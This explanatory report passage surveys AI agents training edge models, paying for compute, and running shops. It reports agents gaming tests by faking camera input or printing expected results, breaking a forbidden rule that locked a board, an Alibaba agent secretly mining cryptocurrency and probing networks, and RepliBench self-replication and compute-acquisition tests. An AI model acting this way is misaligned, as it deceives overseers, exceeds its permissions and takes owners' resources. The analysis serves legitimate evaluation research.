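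Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 18.03%, compared with 14.15% for a human expert's best model, and passed the expert's score by its seventh attempt. Both runs with Claude Opus 4.7 also beat the expert, at 15.23% and 16.93%. The other three successful runs scored between 9% and 12%, and the three smaller language models never produced a working detector.

This is a good result for the agents, but the comparison with the expert is loose. Zhang and colleagues compare the best of 120 agent attempts with a single human score, and they don't report how long the expert worked. They do say that skilled engineers spend weeks on a model of this kind, while a run of ten agent attempts used at most ten hours of training.

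As in PostTrainBench, the agents also saw their test scores as they worked and used each score to decide how long to train the next network, which could inflate the results. Suppose ten networks were equally good and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of half a point. The highest score would be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.8 points too high. Gemini led the expert by 3.9 points. For this kind of luck to explain that lead, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.5 points, which is unlikely with thousands of photographs. Repeated tuning to the same photographs could inflate the scores further. Testing on a second set of photographs, kept back until the end, would have shown how much the scores were inflated, but Zhang and colleagues report no such check. The inflation can't explain much of the advantage of hardware feedback, since agents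 at all three levels saw their test scores.

The speech results need more caution. The agents had to shrink Wav2Vec2, a speech model, so that the STM32N6 could write down speech in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Their instructions were to minimise the phoneme error rate:

phoneme error rate = (wrong + missing + extra phonemes) / phonemes in the correct transcript

In the main text, however, Zhang and colleagues report the feature error rate, which breaks each phoneme down into features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and gives partial credit. Writing *p* for *b* counts as a full phoneme error but gets only one feature wrong. The best agent, Opus 4.7 with hardware feedback, had a feature error rate of 29.1% and a phoneme error rate of 84.9%. Phoneme error rates across all the working programs ranged from 85% to 98%. The programs counted in the 36.7% success rate therefore ran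 on the chip and produced phonemes, but most of those phonemes were wrong.

### Does an agent need the board?

Hardware feedback helps, but agents can do without it on an easier chip, and sometimes on a hard one. In the object-detection task, GPT-5.4 succeeded in four of ten attempts with documentation alone, although its best detector scored only 8.4%, compared with 12.1% with hardware feedback. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the paper's abstract cites as examples of frontier models that "fail entirely" without hardware feedback, did fail at this task without it. On the STM32N6, four runs succeeded with only the score as feedback.

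The experiment also made working without a board harder than it usually is. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that programs that pass the manufacturers' toolchain checks usually also run on the chip. They therefore withheld the toolchains from the agents in the two tasks on shrinking models and blocked internet access. An engineer without a board would still have the toolchain and could read its error messages. The gain from hardware feedback in these tasks therefore comes partly from information the agent could have got from the toolchain and partly from information only the board could provide.

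AutoMCU comes close to the missing comparison, in which an agent has a toolchain but no board. The user states the dataset and the memory limits in ordinary language. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 then proposes a network as a list of layers, and the manufacturer's toolchain works out how much memory it would need and whether the chip supports every operation. AutoMCU discards networks that don't fit before training. It trains the others briefly and adds their accuracy and memory use to a record that guides the next proposal. The feedback comes from the manufacturer's software, although Dai and colleagues call this "hardware-in-the-loop".

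AutoMCU's networks classified 87.6% of the small photographs correctly within limits of 256 kilobytes of working memory and 512 kilobytes of storage. A search took 1.6 hours on average and cost 45 cents. μNAS reached 87.9%, but its search took 174 hours and cost $36, and its network exceeded the memory limit, needing 581 kilobytes. Dai and colleagues also tried two real chips. On the smaller one, with 192 kilobytes of working memory, the network classified 86.4% correctly.

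Most of the time saved probably does not come from the language model. ColabNAS, an older search method without one, also took 1.6 hours under the same limits, although its network was only 56.7% accurate. When Dai and colleagues replaced the model's proposals with random choices, accuracy fell to 82.9% and the search took 3.8 hours, which is still a small fraction of μNAS's time. Both versions tried at most ten networks from a limited set of designs. The language model seems to add about five points of accuracy and save a couple of hours. Even these figures may overstate its effect, because the random version also lacked the filter that discards unsuitable networks early.

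AutoMCU works within narrow limits. The photographs measure 32 × 32 pixels. One of TinyIceNet's radar scenes has 256 times as many pixels, and a network's intermediate results grow in proportion. Every network consists of layers from a fixed list, and someone has to add any other kind of layer that a task needs. Dai and colleagues also wrote the final program around each network and installed it by hand. AutoMCU normally gives each agent only the information it needs, and none of its runs broke down, but when all the agents shared one conversation, half the runs failed, with errors such as invalid tool calls.

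### Power and heat

A toolchain can calculate how much memory a network needs, but current and temperature have to be measured on a board. For the power tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a working object-detection program for the MAX78000 and attached a meter. The agents could change the clock speed, switch off unused parts of the chip and put it to sleep between pictures. A program counted only if it took five live pictures with the camera, analysed each one and reported that it had finished.

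In one version of the task, the agents had to lower the program's peak current from 37.2 milliamps to below 32. A small battery or solar cell can supply only a limited current, and if the chip draws more, the voltage drops and the device may restart. With hardware feedback, 46.7% of attempts met the target.

The other version was to minimise the energy for each cycle of work:

energy = voltage × current, added up over the time the work takes

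The two aims can conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements of the elk camera described below, halving the clock speed from 60 to 30 megahertz lowered the average current by 14.4% but doubled the time, so the energy used was 0.856 × 2 = 1.71 times as high. An agent that looks only at the current would choose the slower clock and drain the battery sooner.

In the energy task, 68.3% of attempts with hardware feedback succeeded, but an attempt counted as a success if the program did its work, even if it saved no energy. The original program used 242.9 millijoules. With hardware feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6's best program used 243.6 and Gemini 3 Flash's used 610.6, two and a half times as much as the original. The other four models saved between 25% and 42%.

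Hardware feedback helped more models produce a working program, but agents with only the documentation achieved the best values. Opus 4.7 lowered the peak current to 17.6 milliamps with only the documentation and to 18.9 with hardware feedback. GPT-5.4 lowered the energy to 137.8 millijoules with only the documentation and to 141.6 with feedback. These gaps are too small to show that feedback makes results worse. The documentation contained example code for setting the clock, so an agent that used it well could learn little more from the meter readings.

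For the temperature tasks, the ESP32-S3 ran a very small language model and sent its output over Wi-Fi, all within 60 seconds. At room temperature, 26.7% of attempts with hardware feedback kept the chip at or below the required 37 °C. GPT-5.4 did best, with a peak of 32.4 °C, compared with 55 °C for the original program.

In the second temperature task, the board lay on a surface at about 33 °C, to imitate a device worn on the body, and the limit was 51 °C. With hardware feedback, 33.3% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 did better without feedback, succeeding in all ten attempts with documentation but only seven with feedback. The limit is also too high for a wearable, since 51 °C burns skin in about two minutes. Zhang and colleagues say that long contact can cause burns above about 44 °C, and even the coolest program in this task peaked at 44.1 °C. None of the agents' programs would therefore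 be safe against the skin all day unless a casing kept the chip away from it.

### How the attempts failed

Most failures were honest mistakes. Agents designed networks that trained well but contained a layer the chip doesn't support, or that needed too much memory once converted. Some programs compiled but hung when the clock speed changed, or never woke from sleep. Some agents called functions from another manufacturer's library. In the temperature tasks, agents slowed the chip's clock to keep it cool and missed the 60-second deadline. Some then mistook the missed deadline for a programming error and kept the clock slow until they ran out of attempts. In the object-detection and speech tasks, successful agents usually started with a simple network that worked on the chip and improved it in small steps, while unsuccessful agents often started with an ambitious design.

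The agents also cheated, as they had in PostTrainBench. To save power, some switched off the camera and gave the network made-up pictures, or wrote programs that printed the expected results without doing the work. In the temperature tasks, they shortened the prompts or sent the output to fewer recipients. A meter can't detect this kind of cheating, because a device that never uses its camera does draw less current. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a language model judge each device's log and behaviour. They checked its decisions in the power tasks by hand and found no errors, but someone who used an agent to avoid manual work would probably skip that check.

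One shortcut disabled the board. The original program for the MAX78000 waited two seconds after starting before it let the chip go into deep sleep, so that a computer could still connect to it. Agents removed this delay to save power, although the instructions forbade it, and the board then locked out the computer until a person reset it by hand. In a laboratory the reset takes a minute, but for a camera on a remote pole it could require a site visit.

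People had prepared much of the work before the agents started. Zhang and colleagues built the test rig, selected the documentation, and supplied the trained models and the data. They set the limits for current and temperature and decided what each program had to do. Once people had wired up the device and defined a numerical goal, the agents chose how to reach that goal.

### An elk camera and a child's wearable

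Zhang and colleagues then used their method in two real projects. The first is for a farmer in the US Pacific Northwest who loses crops to elk on a 7,500-acre farm. He had tried five ordinary wildlife cameras, which needed new batteries every month and sent each picture over the mobile network for about $10 per camera per month. Many pictures showed only moving plants or other animals. A camera that recognises elk by itself could send far fewer pictures.

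The agents shrank an elk classifier to fit the MAX78000, where it is 96.7% accurate. It draws less than 36 milliwatts while analysing a picture and 7 milliwatts on average, so a small solar cell could power it. Zhang and colleagues measured 8 to 12 milliwatts per square centimetre in sunlight, or about 50 milliwatt-hours per square centimetre over five sunny hours. At its average draw, the camera uses 168 milliwatt-hours a day, which would take three to four square centimetres of solar cell before losses. It would also need to store energy for the night.

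The accuracy figure is harder to interpret, because the share of alerts that are wrong depends on how often elk appear. Suppose one picture in a hundred shows an elk and the classifier is equally accurate on pictures with and without elk. Out of 1,000 pictures, it would find nearly all of the ten with elk and raise about 33 false alarms, so roughly three alerts in four would be wrong. Even so, the farmer would have to look at only about 42 pictures instead of 1,000.

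Besides the classifier, Zhang and colleagues designed a circuit board for the camera and wrote software for its long-range radio, because a ready-made library could not communicate with the radio chip. Oscilloscope measurements showed that the first byte the chip returned after being switched on was always wrong, so the new software reads that byte and discards it. The software also lets the radio sleep between messages, which cuts the idle current to about a thirtieth of what it is with standard software. Nothing in the paper suggests that an agent did this work. The team is still developing a weatherproof case and has not reported a field trial.

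The second project is a head-worn device for researchers who study how young children learn to speak. It listens for a child's voice and uses an STM32N6 chip to transcribe the phonemes, so recordings don't have to go to a data centre. It has to run all day on a small battery without getting too warm. Zhang and colleagues report a feature error rate of 8.4%, far below the 29.1% that the best agent reached on the same type of chip in the main experiment. They don't explain the difference or give a phoneme error rate for the wearable.

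The published demonstration uses a recording of about three seconds in which a toddler says "I can do it for him" and an adult replies. The device separated the two voices from the pause between them and got the main phonemes right, but it misheard the beginnings of "can" and "do". Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's training on adult speech and suggest further training on recordings of children. People would again have to collect the recordings and, most likely, label them.

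### How much do expert notes help?

The documentation in Embedded Arena came from experts. In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such knowledge helps an agent. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 42 tasks on each of three microcontroller boards, from reading a button to coordinating several sensors. None of the tasks involves a neural network, but every edge device needs this kind of program around its model. The agent worked without notes, with notes from another Claude model, or with short notes by experienced engineers.

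On the first try, the agent solved 87 of the 126 tasks without notes, 84 with the model's notes and 120 with the engineers' notes. Results varied widely between boards. On the popular Arduino, which has plenty of online material, the agent solved 37 of 42 tasks without notes. On a board with the less common Zephyr software, it solved 24 without notes, 19 with the model's notes and 39 with the engineers' notes.

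The comparison favours the engineers because, before writing their notes, they saw the agent's failed programs for the same tasks, the error messages and what the boards had done. The Claude model wrote its notes from memory, without a data sheet. It might have written much better notes with the same evidence. The agent also had no chance to correct a program after seeing it fail. Li and colleagues therefore show that knowing a board's quirks is valuable, but not whether an agent could learn them by experiment. Such experiments would need an automatic way to check the results. In this study, people spent about 100 hours checking what the boards did, or around three minutes for each of the 1,890 programs.

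### FPGAs and phone chips

A circuit that works in simulation may be impossible to build on an FPGA. In one example from *FPGAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program required so many operations at once that the connections between them could not all be laid out on the chip, although the program had passed simulation.

Wang and colleagues' system writes circuit code from a written description of a task, uses the toolchain's messages to repair errors, and runs the result on a real FPGA. Its best version, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave correct results on 92.3% of the 78 tasks in a benchmark. Without this support, and with ten tries per task, DeepSeek V3.2 produced code that the toolchain could turn into a circuit for 74.4% of the tasks. Its code ran on the FPGA for 61.5% of the tasks and gave correct results for 48.7%.

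These are general computing tasks, so the 92.3% is not evidence that an agent could build a circuit for a whole network such as TinyIceNet, where layers must share the space on the chip. The failed layout example also comes from a large FPGA card for data centres. *LAAFD* (2026) describes a similar system that starts instead from existing C++ programs, turns them into FPGA designs, and uses the toolchain's reports and simulations to make them faster.

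Phones and Nvidia's Jetson boards are easier targets, because ordinary compilers can already translate most networks for them. An agent can leave the work to the compiler and write its own code only where that would be faster. *EdgeKernelBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents manage this by asking language models to write kernels, the routines that carry out a network's operations, for a phone processor, a Jetson and a board with a phone-type graphics chip. In a single try, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote correct code for 64.5% of 650 tasks and beat a well-tuned compiler in 25.5%. Nearly all of its wins were on single operations or small groups of them. It beat the compiler on only one of the 70 tasks that involved a compact network or a similarly complex part of one.

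Zheng and colleagues also built an agent that measures its code on the device and revises it. On 69 of the tasks, all its final programs were correct, compared with 42% when the same language model had a single try. The agent beat the compiler in 43.5% of these tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Code, given the same language model and time, did so in 26.1%.

Studies of code for larger graphics processors suggest that the kind of feedback matters. *KernelBenchX* (2026) found that error messages help agents write correct programs but not faster ones, because the messages don't show whether memory or arithmetic is slowing a program down. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), five rounds of feedback raised the share of correct programs in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used programming system, but lowered it in the internal language of a compiler called TVM, which the models knew less well. Zheng and colleagues'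 agent also works partly in TVM's internal languages, yet all its programs were correct in the end. It divides the work among several agents, each responsible for one level of the code, and sends each measurement to the agent whose level is causing the delay. To program an unfamiliar chip, an agent may therefore need more than a connection to it and a way to measure its performance, and so far people have designed the agents that make good use of the measurements.

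## Can AI agents obtain and pay for compute?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people had bought or rented the graphics processor before the agent started. Clark predicts that agents will do this themselves too. Several companies now sell products that let an agent spend its owner's money with permission, which is called delegated procurement. The evidence on unauthorised procurement comes from simulations and a few incidents.

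### A delegated purchase, step by step

To rent a machine, a customer opens an account, proves who they are, arranges payment, chooses a machine, starts it, and shuts it down when the work is done. Cloud companies have long let software choose, start and stop machines, but a person usually had to open the account, pass the identity check and arrange payment.

Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and software, announced in April that AI agents could open accounts with it, buy services and put an application online. The purchase runs through Stripe Projects, a system from the payment company Stripe. A person signs in to Stripe and tells an agent what to build, and the agent chooses a service from a catalogue. Stripe then confirms the person's identity to Cloudflare, which opens an account for that person and returns an access key that the agent can use. If the person already has a Cloudflare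 account, they have to approve the connection.

Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token that Cloudflare can charge like a card, so the agent never sees the card number. Stripe also limits spending to $100 a month per provider by default. In Cloudflare's demonstration, an agent started without an account and finished with a working application at a web address it had just bought. A person still had to accept Cloudflare's terms of service and add a card if Stripe had none on file.

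The agent never proves an identity of its own. A person signs in, and Stripe vouches for that person from then on. Cloudflare describes a confirmed login rather than a new check of identity documents, so the check is only as reliable as what Stripe already knows about its customer.

The permission also lasts longer and covers more than an owner might expect. According to Stripe, a provider stays connected until the owner removes it, and later projects can use the same connection. The spending limit applies to each provider separately, so with a monthly limit of $100, an agent that uses three providers can spend $300 a month. Stripe offers more than 60 providers.

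Choosing a machine of the right size takes some judgement, but language models could do it by the spring of 2025. In *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, models navigated compute providers' websites and started suitable machines, although the Institute simulated outside services where it could. Shutting a machine down is also technically easy, since Stripe has a single command for removing a service. But the agent has to remember to use it, because a rented machine usually costs the same whether it is training a model or idle. At $2.50 an hour, an H100 forgotten for 30 days would cost $1,800, and a $100 limit would cover only the first 40 hours.

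Cloudflare's agent bought a web address and hosting. Hosting provides compute for running an application, not for training a model. Laravel offers agents compute, databases and queues through Stripe Projects, also for running applications. In May 2026, Stripe listed 32 providers, including hosting companies and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but none that specialises in renting out GPUs.

The simplest way for an agent to get GPUs is an older one, in which a person opens an account with a rental company, adds a card and gives the agent the access key. gpu-lol, a tool designed for use with Anthropic's Claude Code, can then start machines at any of three rental companies. This arrangement is enough for the weak reading of Clark's prediction, and the benchmark in *Import AI 481* already gives agents a budget of this kind.

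### Paying without an account

A purchase through Stripe Projects still depends on somebody's account. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* documentation describes an alternative in which the agent pays for each request as it makes it, without first setting up an account, a payment method and an access key. This alternative uses code 402, "Payment Required", a message that the web's designers included early on but few websites ever sent.

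Cloudflare breaks the exchange into four steps. The agent asks a server for something. The server replies with the price and where to send the money. The agent pays and repeats its request with proof of payment, and the server checks the proof before it delivers.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, designed one such system and named it x402 after the code. It uses stablecoins, digital coins pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Stripe and the start-up Tempo followed in March 2026 with the Machine Payments Protocol, and Visa wrote its rules for card payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in September 2025, supports both cards and stablecoins (Fortune, 2026).

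Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has built x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol into its software for running agents. AWS announced a trial version, developed with Coinbase and Stripe, in May (*Agents that transact*, 2026) and the full version in August (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). The software's payment limits are part of the infrastructure, so they hold even if an agent loses track of its instructions, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max apparently did in PostTrainBench.

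The AWS system also supports a form of x402 in which the buyer approves a maximum and pays only for what it uses. This would suit GPU rental, because nobody knows in advance exactly how long a training run will take. But AWS advertises the system for buying data, tools and web content, and does not mention using it to rent AWS's own machines.

Some sellers accept a cryptocurrency wallet in place of an account. Alchemy, which sells access to blockchain data, lets agents sign up without a human and start with $1 of credit, using the wallet both to identify themselves and to pay. The GPU provider Hyperbolic was accepting stablecoins by 2025, but its instructions begin with a customer logging in to a dashboard and connecting a wallet.

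Agent Cloud, a product from the GPU marketplace io.net, would go further. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026) describes a service through which an agent finds GPUs, rents them and pays in stablecoins or ordinary money, with no identity check. If the description is accurate, an agent with a funded wallet could rent a training machine without human involvement. But BlockEden.xyz is a blockchain company, and a feature list on its blog is weak evidence that any agent has trained a model this way.

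Payment records also don't show whether AI agents have become customers. Supporters of x402 cite hundreds of millions of payments as proof that they have, but *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why the count proves little. An intermediary covers the blockchain's transaction fee, so anyone who benefits from a high count can send payments back and forth almost for free. The blockchain also doesn't record whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent controls a payment.

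The payments are small too. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 11.64 million x402 payments on a blockchain called Base, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each. The average payment would rent an H100 for 79 seconds at $2.49 an hour. That seems closer to the price of a single data query than a training run, although a few payments could be much larger than the average. The paper also counts about 84,300 sellers and 16,900 buyers, but these are blockchain addresses. One company can own thousands of them, so the five-to-one ratio may not reflect the actual numbers of sellers and buyers.

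### Who is the customer?

Rules against money laundering require banks and many payment companies to know who their customers are, and are based on the assumption that a person holds the account. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, asks whether the customer is the person who deployed the agent, or perhaps the company that supplied the model, when an agent controls a wallet. It proposes that whoever deploys an agent should first pass an identity check, that the company running the infrastructure should watch for money laundering, and that the agent should count as an automated process. No country licenses AI agents as financial institutions, so an agent could hardly take on these duties itself.

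*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a longer list of questions called "Know Your Agent". Before a company deals with an agent, it should find out which legal person stands behind the agent, which model it uses, which wallets and keys it holds, how much it may spend, and how its owner can withdraw that authority. The paper stresses that "capability is not authority", so an agent that knows how to rent a GPU may still not have permission to do so.

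Stripe Projects already comes close to what the survey proposes, because a signed-in person is behind every purchase. When an agent pays from a wallet alone, somebody must have put money into it, but the seller may never learn who, or whether that person knows what the agent is buying.

### What does one small model cost?

The bill for a model has two main parts:

cost of a model = GPU hours × price per hour + fees for the agent's own language model

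gpu-lol puts the price of an H100 at about $2.49 an hour and that of an RTX 4090, the TinyIceNet team's card, at $0.34. Rental prices vary between companies and change often, so these are rough figures, but the H100 price fits the rental cost of up to $30 per run in PostTrainBench. For the agent, the table uses the $4.62 in fees from the logged run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model to write Python. It assumes the same fees for the sea-ice network, for which no agent's costs are available.

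| | Small language model, 10 hours on an H100 | Sea-ice network, 3.5 hours on an RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU rental | $24.90 | $1.19 |
| Agent's fees | $4.62 | $4.62 |
| Total | $29.52 | $5.81 |

For the language model, the GPU costs more than five times as much as the agent, so an agent's mistakes can cost more than the agent itself. In the logged run, the training script that timed out used about $14 of GPU time, three times the agent's fees for the whole run. For the sea-ice network, the agent would cost nearly four times as much as the GPU.

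Most projects would need several runs, and a multi-agent system such as TrainExplorer probably costs more in fees, but the total stays low. The small language model would cost $59 if both the rental price and the agent's fees doubled. An object detector in Embedded Arena took at most ten GPU hours, or about $25 on an H100. These figures exclude collecting and labelling data, which can cost far more.

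Agents would also gain little from haggling over such small bills. In *Agentic Edge Intelligence*, Lovén, Farahani and colleagues (2025) imagine markets in which agents bargain with one another for computing power, data and bandwidth. In one example, an agent that looks after factory machines briefly rents GPU capacity from a nearby computer when demand peaks. The agents might hold auctions or barter, and would often have to agree in less than a second.

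The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Bargaining would hardly be worth the effort for training a single model. A 20% discount on ten H100 hours saves $5, about as much as the agent's fees for the entire run. The idea makes more sense for devices that repeatedly need short bursts of compute and can't wait for a distant data centre. A nearby computer could also retrain a camera's model without the pictures being sent far. Lovén and colleagues expect trouble in such markets because agents might hoard capacity or manipulate prices.

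### Taking compute without permission

The fullest tests of unauthorised procurement come from research on a more alarming possibility. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to measure whether an agent could copy itself across the internet without human help. The agent would have to get hold of its own weights, obtain money or compute, install itself on new machines and keep its access to them. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. (One of AISI's pages gives 201 families, which is a misprint.)

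The best of the five models in the published results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so on nine. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because they measure the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)^10

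A score of 50% requires a *p* of only 6.7%, or about one success in 15 attempts. That success rate may be enough where failure has no consequences, but a real cloud company could block an account after the first suspicious attempt.

Identity checks were the clearest obstacle. All the models failed a simple simulated check, although they handled cryptocurrency payments well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. AISI concluded that agents would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without a person's help, but it expected later models to do much better on the check. The tests may have underestimated what the models could do, because some models refused a task once they noticed it was a simulation, or left out parts that seemed unethical.

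Scores have since risen. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, while two models from the summer of 2025 exceeded 60%. These averages don't show whether any model now passes the identity check. In AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the strongest results were again in obtaining compute and money, and the weakest were in installing copies on new machines and keeping access.

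AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The test tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require completing several steps without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI also found "not yet evidence" that models spontaneously try to copy themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The results date from the third quarter of 2025, before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents that now lead the training benchmarks, so current agents can probably do more.

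AISI's doubts also apply more to an agent that copies itself than to one that trains a small model. A copy of a large language model needs a powerful computer for as long as it runs, and renting a single H100 at $2.49 an hour costs about $1,800 a month. A small model needs rented compute only during training. An agent that only trained small models would therefore mainly need the ability the tested models were best at, and could manage without the ones they were worst at.

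An incident at the Chinese company Alibaba shows that an agent may also misuse compute when no one is testing for it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an Alibaba team trained ROME, an agent for programming and other tasks. During training, the company's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting, but the violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs, each time while the agent was using tools and running code.

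The team concluded that the agent had diverted some of its GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. It had also tried to reach parts of the company's network it was not supposed to use. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it. In response, the team added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Axios brought the incident to a wider audience in March with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

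The matching times in the logs are good evidence that the agent's own actions caused the traffic, but the reason for those actions is much less clear. The Alibaba team calls them "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests that they served some other goal, but it doesn't explain how mining would have helped the agent. Its account of the incident also gives no figures for the GPU time lost or the money earned, if there was any. Clark predicts that agents would use money to get compute, whereas this agent used compute it already had to produce money.

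### When access matters more than money

If a small model costs between $6 and $30, a spending limit does little to restrict how many an agent can make. Stripe's default limit of $100 would pay for four ten-hour runs on an H100 every month, or for 84 training runs of a network like TinyIceNet. The limit protects the owner from a ruinous bill, but it doesn't stop an agent from training models the owner didn't want within that amount.

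Under a strong reading of Clark's prediction, an agent might have to earn its own budget, but the amount would still be modest. An agent that sold services at the average x402 price of 5.5 cents would need about 540 sales, or roughly $30, to pay for one small language model. Finding a company willing to rent it a machine with no person behind the account would be harder.

Identity checks therefore matter more than prices, but they work poorly for small jobs. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, which few companies can supply, so checks at those companies would cover most such projects. But many companies sell ten hours on one GPU, and an agent turned away by one could try the next. The checks would be only as effective as those of the least careful seller, unless the law required all sellers to check.

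An agent that already has access doesn't face an identity check. In Alibaba's incident, the agent used GPUs that the company had assigned to the agent's training. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used a key that the researchers had given it for grading. An agent on an office computer with a good graphics card could train a network like TinyIceNet without renting hardware.

Owners who watch only their bills would probably miss such use. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs uses ten GPU hours in 36 seconds, and an extra charge of $25 is easy to overlook in a large cloud bill. Alibaba's team learned of the mining from its firewall, because mining produces unusual network traffic. Training a small model on data already on the machine might not produce any such traffic.

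## Can AI agents get devices bought, installed and maintained?

A model that runs on a chip in a laboratory still has to reach the place where it will work. An agent can send it over the network to existing devices, such as phones, security cameras or the gateways that collect sensor data in factories, or it can get new devices bought and put in place. The two routes need very different things besides software:

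| | Existing devices | New devices |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | None, unless an update fails | Assembling parts, wiring sensors, mounting and aiming the device, repairs |
| Signature | A developer account or signing key in the name of a person or company | Supply contracts, approval for radio equipment, sometimes a lease or permit |
| Owner's permission | Access to the devices and their data | Access to the site, its power and its network |

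### Sending a model to devices already in place

In a typical remote update, the device downloads a file and checks its digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It writes the file to a spare part of its storage, restarts and checks that the new version works. If the check fails, the device goes back to the old version. An agent can run this process without anyone touching the device, but only if it has the key, because the device rejects any file without a valid signature.

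Strangers' phones are harder to reach. The agent would normally have to publish an app through Apple's or Google's store, which requires a developer account in the name of a person or organisation. Each user would then have to choose to install the app.

Small devices also have little room for updates. Keeping the old version as a spare halves the usable storage, so a microcontroller with 2 megabytes has to fit its program and model into 1 megabyte. Slow radios limit updates too. A long-range radio like the elk camera's could plausibly run at 1 kilobit per second. At that rate, a model that filled the MAX78000's 442 kilobytes would take about an hour to arrive, and the radio would draw power the whole time.

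This route is nearly within agents' current abilities if the owner has suitable devices. But the agent can use only the sensors already installed, and many cheap devices accept updates only from their manufacturer.

### What agents have bought so far

Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent can equip a site with sensors. But several agents have run small shops, which also involves finding suppliers, ordering the right goods and getting people to handle them.

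Project Vend began in 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop from a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent quickly found suppliers of unusual goods, but sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online. The purchasing was partly staged, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler and restocked the fridge, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

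Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer Claude models did better. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

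A similar procedure might help with hardware, for example by making an agent check that a camera's connector and voltage match the board. But the agent in the second phase still could not pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Anthropic concluded that the agents needed "a great deal of human support". The improved results are evidence that an agent can find goods and set prices, but not that it can buy without supervision.

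Andon Labs then gave agents more control over real money. The company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card to run a shop, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing a New York Times article, reports that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. If Luna's budget covers the rent, the $30,000 due over those months accounts for nearly half the loss. The founders had not expected much profit.

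Another agent, Mona, uses Google's Gemini model to run a café in Stockholm. The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. By 12 May, it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. That is roughly $200 in sales a day. By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, so sales had probably fallen a long way. On many days, the fees for Mona's language model equalled or exceeded the café's sales. An agent that monitors cameras would have the same problem if it ran all day while nothing went wrong.

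Mona's ordering mistakes are more relevant to installing sensors than whether the shop succeeds, since a shop can fail simply because too few customers come. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and, according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes, 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the model lost track of old orders because they dropped out of the text it could see. An up-to-date stock list, which the agent in Project Vend already had, would prevent many repeat orders. It wouldn't prevent the tomato mistake, because there Mona chose the wrong product. An agent buying hardware could make a similar mistake by ordering an indoor camera for an outdoor pole.

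Agents look much more capable in simulations. In August, Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with $11,182 on average, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In that test, agents competed with each other. Epoch AI describes a single-agent version that includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The simulation usefully tests whether an agent can keep a plan going for a long time, but it can't show whether real customers want the goods, and it leaves out the physical work of moving them.

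### Signatures and permits

Andon Labs' founders signed the lease in San Francisco and helped Luna with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Mona had more trouble in Sweden, where many companies and authorities require BankID, a digital proof of identity that an agent can't obtain. According to tportal's Croatian report on the café, *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, Mona chose suppliers that didn't ask for BankID and signed a three-year electricity contract with one of them without comparing prices. People had to step in for the business registration and tax filings.

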